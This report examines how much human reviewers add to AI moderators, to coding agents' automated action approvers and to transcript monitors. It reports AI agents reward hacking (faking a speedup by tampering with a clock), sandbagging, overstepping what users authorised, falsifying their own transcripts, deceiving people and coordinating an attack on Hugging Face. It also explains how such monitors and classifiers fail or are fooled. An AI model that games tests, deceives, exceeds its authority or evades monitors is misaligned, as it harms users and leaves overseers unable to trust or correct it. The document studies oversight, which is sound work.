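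*Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) describes the owner of an English-teaching business with nearly a million followers who lost her accounts over alleged fraud. She appealed, but Meta refused and ruled out any further review. More than 60,000 people have signed a petition asking Meta to explain its bans and let a person consider appeals. Meta said its older tools had banned all five accounts the *New York Times* asked about. If so, those cases aren't evidence against the new systems, but they do show the harm a mistake does when users can't reach anyone who will correct it.

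Both accounts could be true. Suppose human reviewers make 100 mistakes on a set of posts, 70 in English and 30 in other languages. If the AI makes 42 in English and 45 in other languages, it makes 13% fewer mistakes overall but 50% more outside English. Staff who handle complaints in those languages would notice a sharp rise in mistakes. Interviews can reveal this problem but can't measure it, since employees hear mostly about decisions that went wrong.

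Nor does the 13% reveal whether people still have anything to add. On a yes/no question, whenever the reviewer and the AI disagree, exactly one of them is wrong. If both judge the same posts, then

human mistakes − AI mistakes = AI right where the human is wrong − human right where the AI is wrong

With 100 human mistakes and 87 AI mistakes, the difference is 13 in every row of this table:

| Both wrong | AI right, human wrong | Human right, AI wrong |
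|---|---|---|
| 87 | 13 | 0 |
| 50 | 50 | 37 |
| 0 | 100 | 87 |

In the first row, people correct none of the AI's mistakes, and Meta could replace them without losing accuracy. In the last row, a person has the right answer every time the AI makes a mistake. Meta's result fits both rows. A company can't tell from separate error rates for people and machines how often people are right when the AI is wrong, however precisely it measures those rates.

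Meta could fill this gap in the evidence using posts on which its reviewers and its AI disagree. It says it will deploy each AI system only once the system consistently outperforms current methods, so it presumably already has verdicts from both reviewers and AI on many of the same posts. Independent judges would decide the disputed posts without knowing which verdict came from the AI, and report the results separately for each language. The sample should include posts that neither users nor software had reported, to avoid the problem of selective labels.

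Such a study would also have to weight mistakes by severity, since wrongly deleting a business account does far more damage than wrongly hiding a comment.

### What platforms report under the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) already requires platforms to publish figures on the accuracy of their automated moderation. Platforms with more than 45 million users in the EU must report twice a year and break these figures down by official EU language. The first reports to use a common template appeared in early 2026 and cover the second half of 2025. The European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity* (2026) explains that outsiders can compare the reports with a public database in which platforms record individual moderation decisions.

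*Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) makes that comparison for eight platforms, using 630 million database entries. The template includes accuracy, precision (the share of flagged items that really break the rules) and recall (the catch rate). Most platforms reported values close to 1, but Facebook's recall was 0.52 and YouTube's, excluding advertisements, was 0.0015.

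The three figures together also reveal something about the material on which each platform tested its software. If they all describe the same set of items, then

1 − accuracy = base rate × [1 − recall + recall × (1 − precision) ÷ precision]

Solving for the base rate gives very different answers:

| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Implied base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.52 | At most about 1% |
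| YouTube, excluding ads | 0.9892 | 0.8635 | 0.0015 | 1.1% |
| X | 0.9884 | 0.9980 | 0.9865 | 75% |
| TikTok | 0.918 | 0.976 | 0.938 | 96% |
| Snapchat | 0.84 | 0.94 | 0.95 | No value fits |

TikTok's recall of 0.938 and Facebook's of 0.52 aren't comparable. TikTok's figures imply a set made up almost entirely of violations, perhaps items its systems had already flagged. Facebook's could come from something closer to a random sample of posts, which would include many more of the violations its software misses. Facebook's recall may be lower because it searched more thoroughly for those misses. Snapchat's three figures can't all describe the same set of items, possibly because they are averages over several systems.

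YouTube's accuracy of 98.9% is no better than that of a system that flagged nothing, given the same base rate. Its recall of 0.0015 is hard to believe. YouTube's report lists about 30 million actions taken on its own initiative in the half-year, excluding advertisements. If software with that precision and recall had taken them all, there would have been about 17 billion violations. The recall figure probably measures something other than the share of violations that YouTube's software catches.

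The figures by language could help test what Meta's employees say about mistakes outside English. Facebook and Instagram reported on all 24 official languages, but those reports cover a period before the change announced in March, so an analyst would need to compare them with later ones. X covered only seven languages. Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube gave figures by country instead, and Pinterest gave no breakdown by language or country.

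Studying human review also requires knowing which decisions involved a person, and the platforms' reports conflict with the database on this. Facebook and Instagram reported extensive automated moderation but marked none of their database entries as fully automated. X marked nearly all of its entries as involving no automation, even though it acted almost instantly. The database contains about 170,000 of the 30 million actions in YouTube's report.

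Better figures of the same kind still wouldn't measure what human reviewers add, because they wouldn't show how much the reviewers' catches overlap with the software's. Regulators could learn most of what is missing by also asking for the reviewers' catch rate on a random sample of posts that the software had passed.

### People and models on the same videos

*AI vs. Human Moderators* (Levi, Levi and colleagues, 2025) compared professional reviewers with six AI models on brand safety, which means keeping advertisements away from content that advertisers want to avoid. All four authors work for Zefr, a company in that business. The reviewers and the models, which can process images as well as text, judged the same 1,500 social media videos, 500 in each of three categories: drugs, alcohol and tobacco; death, injury and war; and content for children. The reviewers watched at most the first minute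 of each video.

| | Precision | Catch rate | F1 | Cost for all the videos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human reviewers | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.98 | $974 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.84 | 0.98 | 0.91 | $56 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.91 | $28 |
| GPT-4o | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.87 | $419 |

F1 is an average of precision and the catch rate that stays low if either is low. The best models scored 0.91 and people scored 0.98. Gemini 2.0 Flash caught slightly more of the unsuitable videos than people did, so people scored higher than it only because they raised fewer false alarms.

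That advantage would matter much more in ordinary use. About 55% of the test videos were unsuitable, which obscures how often the model wrongly flagged harmless ones. The published figures imply that Gemini 2.0 Flash flagged about 23% of harmless videos, while the reviewers flagged 2.4%. If 1% of videos were unsuitable, only about 4% of the model's flags would be correct, compared with about 29% of the reviewers'.

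The models' mistakes often came from single words. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.2 linked a lawn-care video called "grass dealer" to drugs, and all six models put a Japanese video about caffeine addiction in the same category. The models generally did worse on videos that weren't in English, which fits what Meta's employees describe.

The reviewers' 0.98 is less reliable than it looks, because it was measured against the judgement of a senior colleague who checked only a sample of their work. On the other videos the reviewer's verdict apparently stood, so a model that disagreed was automatically counted as wrong, a problem called criterion contamination. In one video about a fictional serial killer, all six models detected the violent theme that the reviewer missed, but they were counted as correct only because the senior colleague changed the label. The senior colleague also came from the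 same company and probably shared the reviewers' reading of its rules, so a panel of outsiders might have agreed with the models more often.

Levi and colleagues give a few disputed videos as examples but don't report how often people were right where a model was wrong. Their scores can't show how much a reviewer would add to Gemini, though they suggest that most of the benefit would come from clearing false alarms. Newer models have replaced all six they tested, so the gap of 0.07 in F1 describes early 2025. Zefr has published the videos and labels, so a new study could have current models and new reviewers label the same videos, then send every disagreement to outside judges. It would need to add some unpublished videos, because current models may have been trained on the published labels.

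## How well do people catch dangerous actions when they approve them one by one?

People who use coding agents can stop an action before it happens, whereas content moderators usually judge posts that already exist. Before the agent runs a command that could change or send something, it shows the user a permission prompt and waits for approval. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI began to replace these approvals with automated ones, and Anthropic tested people and its approval software on the same dangerous commands.

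### One dangerous command per session

For the test described in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to work with Claude Code, its coding agent, in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved the dangerous command, which did not run either way.

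The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode, a classifier that approves or blocks actions in the user's place, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed the same.

Anthropic published these results in August to justify making auto mode the default in its own product for most individual and team subscribers. The gap is probably too large to be explained by the company's interest in the result, but Anthropic doesn't report how many different commands it used. If there were only a few, all 116 of the classifier's misses could come from one or two commands that it always allows. Anthropic also doesn't say whether it randomized when the dangerous prompt appeared. If it didn't, the testers who had answered 50 prompts may have been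 the ones who clicked fastest from the start, in which case the fall from 17% to 5% would overstate the effect of fatigue.

### Six of the classifier's 116 misses

The two totals alone don't show what the testers added. The testers could have blocked anywhere from none to all of the 116 commands that the classifier allowed, so people and software together could have stopped between 89% and 100%. If the testers' errors were independent of the classifier's, the testers would have blocked about 16 of the 116.

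Anthropic published enough to settle the question. Auto mode blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, and testers blocked 6 that auto mode allowed. Subtraction gives the rest of the joint table:

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers blocked 15% of the commands that the classifier caught but only 5% of those it missed. Assuming every command was different, independent errors would be very unlikely to produce a gap this large, so the testers and the classifier seem to have had trouble with the same commands. Blocking every command that either of them rejected would have raised the catch rate from the classifier's 89.0% to 89.6%.

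The testers may have noticed even fewer than the six dangerous commands they blocked. In ordinary use, people reject about 3% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Someone who rejected 3% at random would block three or four of the 116 dangerous commands on average, and six or more about one time in seven. To show whether the testers recognized the six as dangerous, Anthropic would have to report how often they rejected harmless prompts.

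When the classifier in auto mode blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer route or asks the user for permission. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, it returns to manual approval. A user who can overrule a block acts as a confirming filter. If users answered these requests as the testers answered theirs, they would let through 800 of the 937 blocked commands. An experiment with a similar arrangement gives little reason to rely on users looking harder at blocked commands, though they presumably would.

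*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports an experiment in which people from outside the software industry supervised an assistant through 18 scripted actions. Seven went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. For one group, a model approved eight harmless actions and referred the other ten to the person, including all seven that overreached. People in this group approved 46% of the overreaching actions. A second group, which decided on every action without a model, approved 40%. Blocking every action the model referred would have stopped all seven, but it would also have blocked 3 of the 11 actions that the task required.

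Some of these approvals were reasonable. Yan counts an action as overreach if the task didn't call for it, but the user may still want it. More than 80% of people in both groups let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight. Excluding that call, the approval rates fall to 40% for people with the model and 32% for people without it. The rates therefore include both lapses of attention and decisions the user was entitled to make.

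### What a 97% approval rate can show

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, which Anthropic takes as a sign that many click by reflex. The planted commands support that view, but the approval rate alone can't establish it. If 3% of an agent's requests should be refused, a perfect reviewer would approve 97%, but so would someone who refused 3% at random and caught almost none of the bad requests. If only one request in a thousand is bad, a 97% approval rate means that people refuse far more requests than they need to.

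A high refusal rate is also poor evidence of care. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) tested automated approvers on coding tasks. One of them, TS-Guard, blocked 39% of the commands it reviewed in one set, but it blocked the command that caused the harm in only 8.8% of the dangerous tasks and wrongly blocked harmless counterparts just as often.

Approval rates also leave out people who have stopped reviewing. By June 2026, nearly half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of them, the user had allowed the agent to act without asking. In 31, the prompt gave too little information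 to judge the action. For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine but doesn't show what the script will do.

The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, so they evidently engage with some of what it shows them. Plans are easier to judge than commands because they describe in ordinary language what the agent would do, and users know what they wanted. But users can reject a plan because they prefer another approach, so the 39% doesn't show that they would find more dangers in plans than in commands.

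*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed software practitioners. Of the 107 who answered questions about permissions, 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skim them, and 21% said they approve by default. More than three-quarters said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. If they do, an average over all prompts understates how carefully they review the requests that matter most. But these answers are self-reported, and Anthropic's testers approved most of the clearly dangerous commands they saw.

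Anthropic also looked for harm in real sessions from May and June 2026. It found that 6.3% of manually approved sessions contained a harmful action on the level of damage to a live production system that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of auto mode sessions. This is much weaker evidence than the experiment because users had chosen their own mode, a model graded the harm, and the sample contained only sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had already flagged. If those systems flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto mode sessions, for example, harm would occur in 6.3 of every 10,000 manual sessions and 7.2 of every 10,000 auto mode sessions, reversing the result.

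### The error rates of the automated approvers

Anthropic published less favorable results when it introduced auto mode in March 2026. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that a fast filter first checks each action and blocks it if its safety is uncertain. If the filter flags an action, the model reasons about it at length and makes the final decision. Both stages receive the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't use those explanations to get an action approved.

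| | Fast filter | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked, of 10,000 real ones | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Dangerous actions missed, of 52 real ones | 6.6% | 17% |
| Attempts to leak data missed, of 1,000 artificial ones | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage is another confirming filter. It removes about 95% of the false alarms but more than doubles the share of real dangerous actions that get through.

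In August the classifier missed 11% of the planted commands, but this doesn't show that it had improved. The earlier miss rate was based on only 52 real cases, so the true rate could have been anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The two sets also contained different kinds of danger. The planted commands were clearly dangerous, whereas the real cases were "overeager" actions, in which the agent tried to help but went further than the user had authorised.

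The 52 cases also came from sessions in which an Anthropic employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later. A person may therefore have caught some of the roughly nine that the classifier missed, which would be direct evidence that human reviewers add something, but Anthropic doesn't say how many. The set can't give a fair comparison between people and the classifier, because it leaves out every dangerous action that nobody noticed.

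OpenAI made a similar change to Codex, its coding agent. Codex does most of its work in a sandbox, a restricted area where it can do little damage, and asks permission to act outside it. With Auto-review, a second agent answers these requests. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the effect with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. All but 720 stayed inside the sandbox. Auto-review approved 713 of the 720 and denied 7. Codex found a safer alternative to 4 of the denied actions and stopped to ask the user about the other 3, so people answered 3 requests instead of 720.

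Auto-review denied 90.3% of artificial cases in which an agent overstepped and 99.3% of certain prompt-injection attacks, in which hidden instructions in a web page or file try to take control of the agent. The tests didn't include human reviewers for comparison. Its approval rate of about 99% comes from requests that users had approved. Trębacz and colleagues treated denials of these requests as friction for the user, but some of the denied requests may have been dangerous in ways the user overlooked. A sample of approved requests also can't show how often people refuse something that Auto-review would allow.

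They warn that red-teamers, who attack a system to find its weaknesses, sometimes misled Auto-review into approving commands. They also say it doesn't protect against a model that hides its intentions, because the model could make a harmless-looking request or act inside the sandbox, where Auto-review doesn't check actions.

### Why people miss rare dangers

Part of the testers' poor performance was predictable from research on visual search. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* recounts that Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues found in 2005 that people missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, but 30% when 1% did. Experts also miss more targets when targets are rare. In a study by Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Wolfe, described in *even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases*, specialists missed 30% of cancers mixed into their normal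 clinical work and 12% of the same cancers in a set where cancer was common.

The rarity of each kind of danger also matters. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item in luggage. They found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. A reviewer who watches for deleted files may likewise miss an unusual way of leaking a password.

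*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 results from 29 publications to find out what changes when targets become rare. People's ability to distinguish targets from other things didn't reliably change, but they required much more evidence before reporting a target. As a result, they missed targets more often and usually raised fewer false alarms. Professionals and novices didn't reliably differ. Smaller studies found larger effects, so the published average may be too high.

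This finding matters for measuring what reviewers add, because a reviewer who flags fewer transcripts may still be just as able to tell harmful ones from harmless ones. If the reviewer's suspicion follows two bell curves of equal width, one for harmful transcripts and one for harmless ones, the reviewer in the invented queue could catch 85% of harmful transcripts instead of 50% by accepting a false alarm rate of 15% instead of 2%. An approve button records only whether the reviewer's suspicion crossed their own threshold.

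Caruso and colleagues report that immediate feedback makes the effect larger, perhaps because it keeps confirming that targets are rare. Something similar may happen when a user approves command after command and nothing goes wrong. Planting known targets can counteract the effect, but Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) found that the benefit depended on how closely the planted targets resembled the real ones (*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*).

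Attention can also decline over time. A third of the practitioners in the survey by Salerno and colleagues said they had become less careful about permission requests. Classic vigilance research concerns brief signals that a tired observer can miss by looking away. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that a medical image, by contrast, stays in view until the expert moves on. A permission prompt also stays on the screen, so a user who misses the danger has usually decided too soon that it was safe.

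The approval prompt also puts the agent's proposal first. Mitchell and colleagues list several biases that incline people to accept it, including automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong. They add that the user who wants the task finished also has to decide whether to interrupt it, and they recommend giving oversight to someone who doesn't benefit from approval.

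Mitchell and colleagues expect reviewers to get worse at catching dangerous actions. As a machine takes over more work, its operators lose the practice and awareness they need when it fails, which Lisanne Bainbridge called an "irony of automation" in 1983. Mitchell and colleagues argue that agents could make this worse if developers treat approvals as a sign of success and train on them. If tired users approved confident, easily skimmed summaries, the agent would learn to write more of them, and users would check these even less carefully. Critics reply that people will adapt, as they did with search engines. Mitchell and colleagues answer that authorising an agent's actions as it works demands much more attention than judging search results. The predicted feedback loop from training on approvals is plausible, but their paper draws mostly on research into other kinds of work, and nobody has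 yet measured the effect in coding agents.

### What it costs to keep people alert

Better AI can also make careful review harder to pay for. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School call this the human-AI contracting paradox. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) uses a simple model in which an AI makes an error with probability p. The reviewer can either make an effort, at a cost of c, and catch the error with probability q, or make no effort and pass on the AI's answer.

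Suppose an employer pays w whenever the final answer is right. Effort raises the chance of being paid by p × q, so it is worth making only if

w ≥ c ÷ (p × q)

If a careful check costs the reviewer 1 unit and catches half of the errors, the payment for a right answer must be at least 20 units to make checking worthwhile when the AI is wrong 10% of the time. The minimum rises to 200 units at an error rate of 1% and 2,000 units at 0.1%. The employer has to pay this amount for nearly every case, because nearly every answer is right whether or not anyone checks it.

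Other payment schemes can avoid this. If 1% of cases contained an error and reviewers caught half of them, a bonus of 200 for each error caught would cost the employer an average of 1 per case. But the employer would need to know which corrections were right, and to penalise false alarms so that reviewers don't reject everything. Planted cases would let the employer check the corrections and control how often errors appear.

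Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* notes that an employer might respond by relying on the AI completely, or even by choosing a less reliable one that keeps people engaged. It suggests using AI that is predictably strong at some tasks and weak at others, so that people know when to check its work. Those strengths and weaknesses may be hard to learn on the job. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) cites work by de Véricourt and Gurkan showing that people who supervise a machine may never learn whether it is better than they are, partly because of how they choose what to verify.

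Most people who approve a coding agent's actions do so to finish their own work, not as hired reviewers, and each check delays them. One developer told Salerno and colleagues that having to click something every ten seconds defeats the purpose of working faster.

### Was the task badly designed?

The strongest reason not to generalise from the 13.6% is that it measures habitual clicking on a poor interface. A prepared expert with time and context might do far better. Some misses in visual search also come from habitual responses. Fleck and Mitroff (2007) found that people often knew a rare target was there but had already given the usual answer, and that misses fell sharply when they could correct themselves.

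The best evidence about agents comes from Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*. They studied actions that can look harmless alone. For instance, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals, and the agent later asks to send the auditor a file called report.csv. The tool and the recipient are both permitted, but the agent built the file from the raw invoices. Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe, on one of four screens:

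| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests blocked | Harmless requests blocked | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 45% | 8% | 16 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 57% | 10% | 23 seconds |
| Details, user's instructions and a full log | 68% | 13% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the action's consequence | 76% | 14% | 33 seconds |

People also became more suspicious of harmless requests, but that explains only part of the gain. If suspicion follows the same bell curves as before, greater suspicion alone would have raised the catch rate from 45% to about 57%. Most of the improvement came from showing more information. The last step only reorganised the facts. Its uncertainty interval runs from 20 percentage points fewer unsafe approvals to 4 points more, so it may have had no effect.

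So screen design matters a great deal, although these volunteers saw unsafe actions far more often than a real user would. Better screens also take longer to read. If one request in 10,000 is unsafe and the catch rates stay the same, replacing the short description with the best screen adds about 150 hours of reading for each extra unsafe action caught.

Even with the best screen, the reviewer still depends on the monitor, because software has to trace where the file came from and write the statement about its consequence. In a separate test, Hossain and colleagues' software detected 89% of 120 violations. The volunteers saw only correct statements, but in real use the screen wouldn't show a violation that the software missed, so the reviewer would probably miss it too.

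The testers in Anthropic's experiment also weren't working on their own projects, so they had little of the private knowledge that real users have about what they want. The classifier may lack that same knowledge. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined for its earlier report, the classifier had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up the PR" (a set of proposed code changes) knows whether they want it to overwrite the project's history, but the classifier has to infer this from the conversation.

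Anthropic accepts part of this argument. In its earlier report, the company calls auto mode "arguably a regression" for anyone who approves every action carefully, and in August it still advised users to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. It has not published any measurement of how much such careful users would catch.

A fairer test would use a mix of dangerous and harmless actions that auto mode allows. One group of developers would judge them on their own projects, with the consequences spelled out and enough time to investigate, while another group saw the ordinary prompts. If the first group caught many more than 6 in 116 of the dangerous actions the classifier missed, without rejecting many more harmless ones, the current prompts would be keeping developers from using what they know. If it caught about as few, better prompts would not be enough to justify asking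 people to approve each action.

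## What do people add when they review AI transcripts after the fact?

Someone who reads a transcript after an agent has finished can see the whole job, whereas a user approving commands sees one request at a time. Any harm may already have happened, but the reviewer can work out what went wrong and look for the same problem elsewhere. The main obstacle is the length of the transcripts. Language models now do most of the reading, and researchers have begun to compare the models' judgments with human labels.

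### Transcripts with human labels

METR was using language-model monitors to check whether agents had cheated in its tests, but it had no labelled transcripts to test the monitors on. METR's *MALT dataset of natural and prompted behaviors* (2025) describes the collection it built, which contains 10,919 transcripts of agents working on software and research tasks. Most of the labels concern reward hacking (cheating on a task's scoring) and sandbagging (deliberately hiding ability).

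METR's staff and contractors reviewed 2,690 of the transcripts. They found that 1,014 were harmless and 1,676 showed some behaviour of interest. The agent behaved that way unprompted in only 171 of these, including 103 cases of reward hacking. In the other 1,505, METR had instructed the agent to sandbag or sabotage its work, then used a second model to remove mentions of the instruction from the agent's written reasoning.

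Each monitor scored transcripts from 0 to 10. METR estimated that its researchers had time to handle a false alarm rate of about 5% during an evaluation. At that rate, the best monitors caught 87% of the reward hacking and 78% of the sandbagging. People contribute to these catch rates even if they never find a new case, because without anyone to clear false alarms, a team would need a stricter threshold and catch less.

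The monitors also missed some cases that METR considers obvious. In one, an agent that was supposed to speed up a program instead tampered with the clock so that the program appeared to run 1,000 times faster. OpenAI's o4-mini gave this transcript a score of 0, with the incorrect explanation that the agent hadn't interfered with any timers. METR found its reward hacking cases by searching for unusual scores and telltale keywords, with some help from a model, and then having people read the transcripts. Software could do much of that search, so people don't deserve all the credit for finding the cases the monitors missed.

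### Newer auditors and many more transcripts

A year later, *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) reran the test with newer models, including GPT-6 Astra. At the same 5% false alarm rate, the best AI auditors caught nearly all of the reward hacking and about 80% of the sandbagging.

After a year of progress, models were clearly better at detecting reward hacking but barely better at detecting sandbagging. METR warns that sandbagging can look harmless in any single transcript, so some of it may leave no trace there. If so, a person reading the same transcript would miss it too. Part of the improvement on reward hacking may have come from newer models training on the transcripts, about two-thirds of which METR had published.

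Hall and Thompson's auditors still missed some of the trickier cases, and the harder the team tried to catch every problem, the more false alarms it had to check. The monitor in the invented queue has about the same error rates as these auditors have on sandbagging, and it raises six false alarms for every harmful transcript it catches. If one transcript in 10,000 were harmful, it would raise about 625 for each one it caught. At the scale of a large AI company, people could not check them all. The Anthropic figures cited earlier imply that its monitors screen at least 50 million transcripts a week, so a 5% false alarm rate would produce at least 2.5 million false alarms a week, while people there review about 50 transcripts.

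Hall and Thompson conclude that the models they tested don't seem suitable where it is very important to catch nearly every case, but that they are extremely useful for estimating how common misbehaviour is. When misbehaviour is rare, the second use also depends on people. An analyst can correct the share of flagged transcripts for the auditor's errors:

share harmful = (share flagged − false alarm rate) ÷ (catch rate − false alarm rate)

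In the queue, this gives (5.75% − 5%) ÷ (80% − 5%) = 1%, which is correct. But the analyst has to know the false alarm rate very precisely. A test on 1,014 harmless transcripts, the number METR's reviewers confirmed, measures a 5% rate only to within about 1.3 percentage points, so the estimated share of harmful transcripts could be anything from 0 to 2.7%. The analyst would get a better estimate by having people check a random 200 of the 575 flags. If the catch rate really is 80%, the estimate would then be roughly 70 to 130 harmful transcripts.

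### Why agreement with the labels doesn't measure what people add

Both tests use the human label as the right answer, so they can't credit an auditor that notices something the labellers missed.

Most of the labels for misbehaviour are also weak evidence of how well people read transcripts. METR knew what to expect in 1,505 of the 1,676 cases because it had asked for the behaviour. A reviewer in ordinary use would have only the edited transcript, and might miss many of the cases that the monitors missed.

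The dataset could still help measure what people add. The best monitor in METR's test would have missed about 330 of the 1,505 prompted transcripts. New reviewers could read those, mixed with harmless ones, without knowing which were which. The estimate of their catch rate on the monitor's misses would be accurate to within about 5 percentage points. The same study wouldn't work for reward hacking, because the best monitor missed only about 13 of the 103 cases.

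MALT also contains some evidence about transcripts that nobody had flagged. METR presumed that another 8,229 transcripts were harmless because its searches had found nothing in them. From the transcripts that people did check, it estimates that 6% of these "harmless" labels are wrong, or about 490 transcripts. That is nearly three times the 171 unprompted cases in the reviewed set. Human reviewers evidently find things that METR's searches missed. However, many of the 490 may be mild, since METR also labelled behaviour such as solving a task by brute force. The newer AI auditors might also have found most of the 490.

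### Three investigators and 1,300 transcripts

A real investigation better shows what people do when there is far too much to read. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 of them communicated through an unauthorised message board, and about 700 joined the attack. Two METR researchers and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating what the agents had done and why. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the incident and the investigation's methods.

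The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of one), and 1.2 million entries from the message board. Even if the average transcript had only a million tokens, one person reading 250 words a minute would need about 65,000 hours to read the transcripts, or more than 30 years of full-time work. Instead, the investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol read them, using roughly $400,000 of model credits from OpenAI. They ran twelve sweeps, each searching every transcript for one kind of behaviour, such as deceiving people. The model wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis.

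The investigators warn that the analysts were often unreliable. One left a large amount of data out of a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The analysts also tended to adopt the perspective of the agent they were reviewing. For example, an agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to a private Hugging Face project and gave the change an innocent description. The analyst that wrote this up didn't make clear that the agent had been malicious and deceptive. When the investigators asked a second analyst to review the behaviour, it suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, partly because other agents on the message board had approved the change.

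GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack and made up about 5% of the agents. The investigators didn't notice it lying in its analysis, but they aren't confident they would have noticed if it had.

### What the people contributed

The investigators' findings depended on what they chose to look for and how they defined it. Their first sweep for deception missed that some agents had falsified parts of their own transcripts. After follow-up analysis turned up examples, the investigators added a sweep for tampering, which found at least 96 transcripts with falsified entries. It still missed some cases, including tampering by the agent that had started the main message board. A narrow definition of interest in tampering covered about 20% of the agents, while earlier, looser definitions covered around 50%.

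The investigators also checked whether they had all the evidence, since no monitor can flag a transcript it never receives. OpenAI first gave them about 285 transcripts. The investigators had an AI analyst take 100 random messages from the board and search for the agents that wrote them. It found the agents behind only three of the 15 messages about the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI repeated the test with more messages, agreed that most of the relevant activity was missing, and supplied a much fuller set. In a new test, the analyst identified the likely author of 99 out of 100 messages. Software did the searching, but people suspected that transcripts were missing and persuaded OpenAI to supply them.

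Much of the remaining human work was checking. The investigators read selected passages and messages, talked to nine OpenAI researchers, and compared their reconstructed timeline with 20 exact times that OpenAI looked up for them. When they saw that a classifier couldn't reliably tell two categories of message apart, they merged the categories.

People made mistakes too. Until their third visit, the investigators thought "PHASEONE" was a stage of the agents' project, when it was part of an agent's name. They also expect that the analysts made errors nobody has caught.

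The report identifies several kinds of human contribution but doesn't measure how much each added. Wijk and colleagues believe a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the AI analysts' errors. They also say they couldn't have done a similar investigation in six days without AI. Both claims are plausible, but neither comes from a controlled comparison. A future investigation could save the AI analysts' conclusions before anyone corrects them, then ask outside judges to score both those and the final conclusions. The judges would need to work from the original transcripts, because the final report relies on the same analysts.

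### People can adopt the agent's perspective too

Human reviewers are also easily persuaded by an agent's account of its work. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 people, using an agent that operates a web browser. In the first, employees of a large technology company supervised the agent on three everyday tasks, such as working out whether annual aquarium passes would save a family money. Of the 31 attempts that didn't run out of time or hit technical faults, 16 ended in a wrong result. One participant read in the agent's log that it had put three items in a shopping cart and believed the log, although the browser showed only two.

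In the second study, people used three kinds of summary to judge whether the agent's answer to a finished task was right. They found the fewest errors when the summary was a flowchart of the agent's process. When they accepted a wrong answer, they often explained that the process had seemed reasonable.

The third study tested a new interface that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it (Hedges' g = −0.65), but their accuracy barely changed (g = 0.18), though twelve people are too few to rule out a moderate effect. When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right (g = 0.85). An operator who measured only speed and confidence would have judged the interface a success.

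None of the three studies included an automated monitor, so they can't show what people would add to one. The first does suggest that users judge results partly by standards they haven't yet stated, which a monitor can't apply. Participants' idea of a correct result was partly subjective and often changed as the agent worked, and one participant noticed an error but considered it acceptable.

### Finding a problem that nobody has described

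In the MALT tests, researchers told the monitor what kind of behaviour to look for. A person may be more useful before anyone knows the behaviour exists. While labelling transcripts, METR's team found behaviours it hadn't planned to label, such as agents writing known answers into their code or remarking that a task looked like a test. METR then added labels for them.

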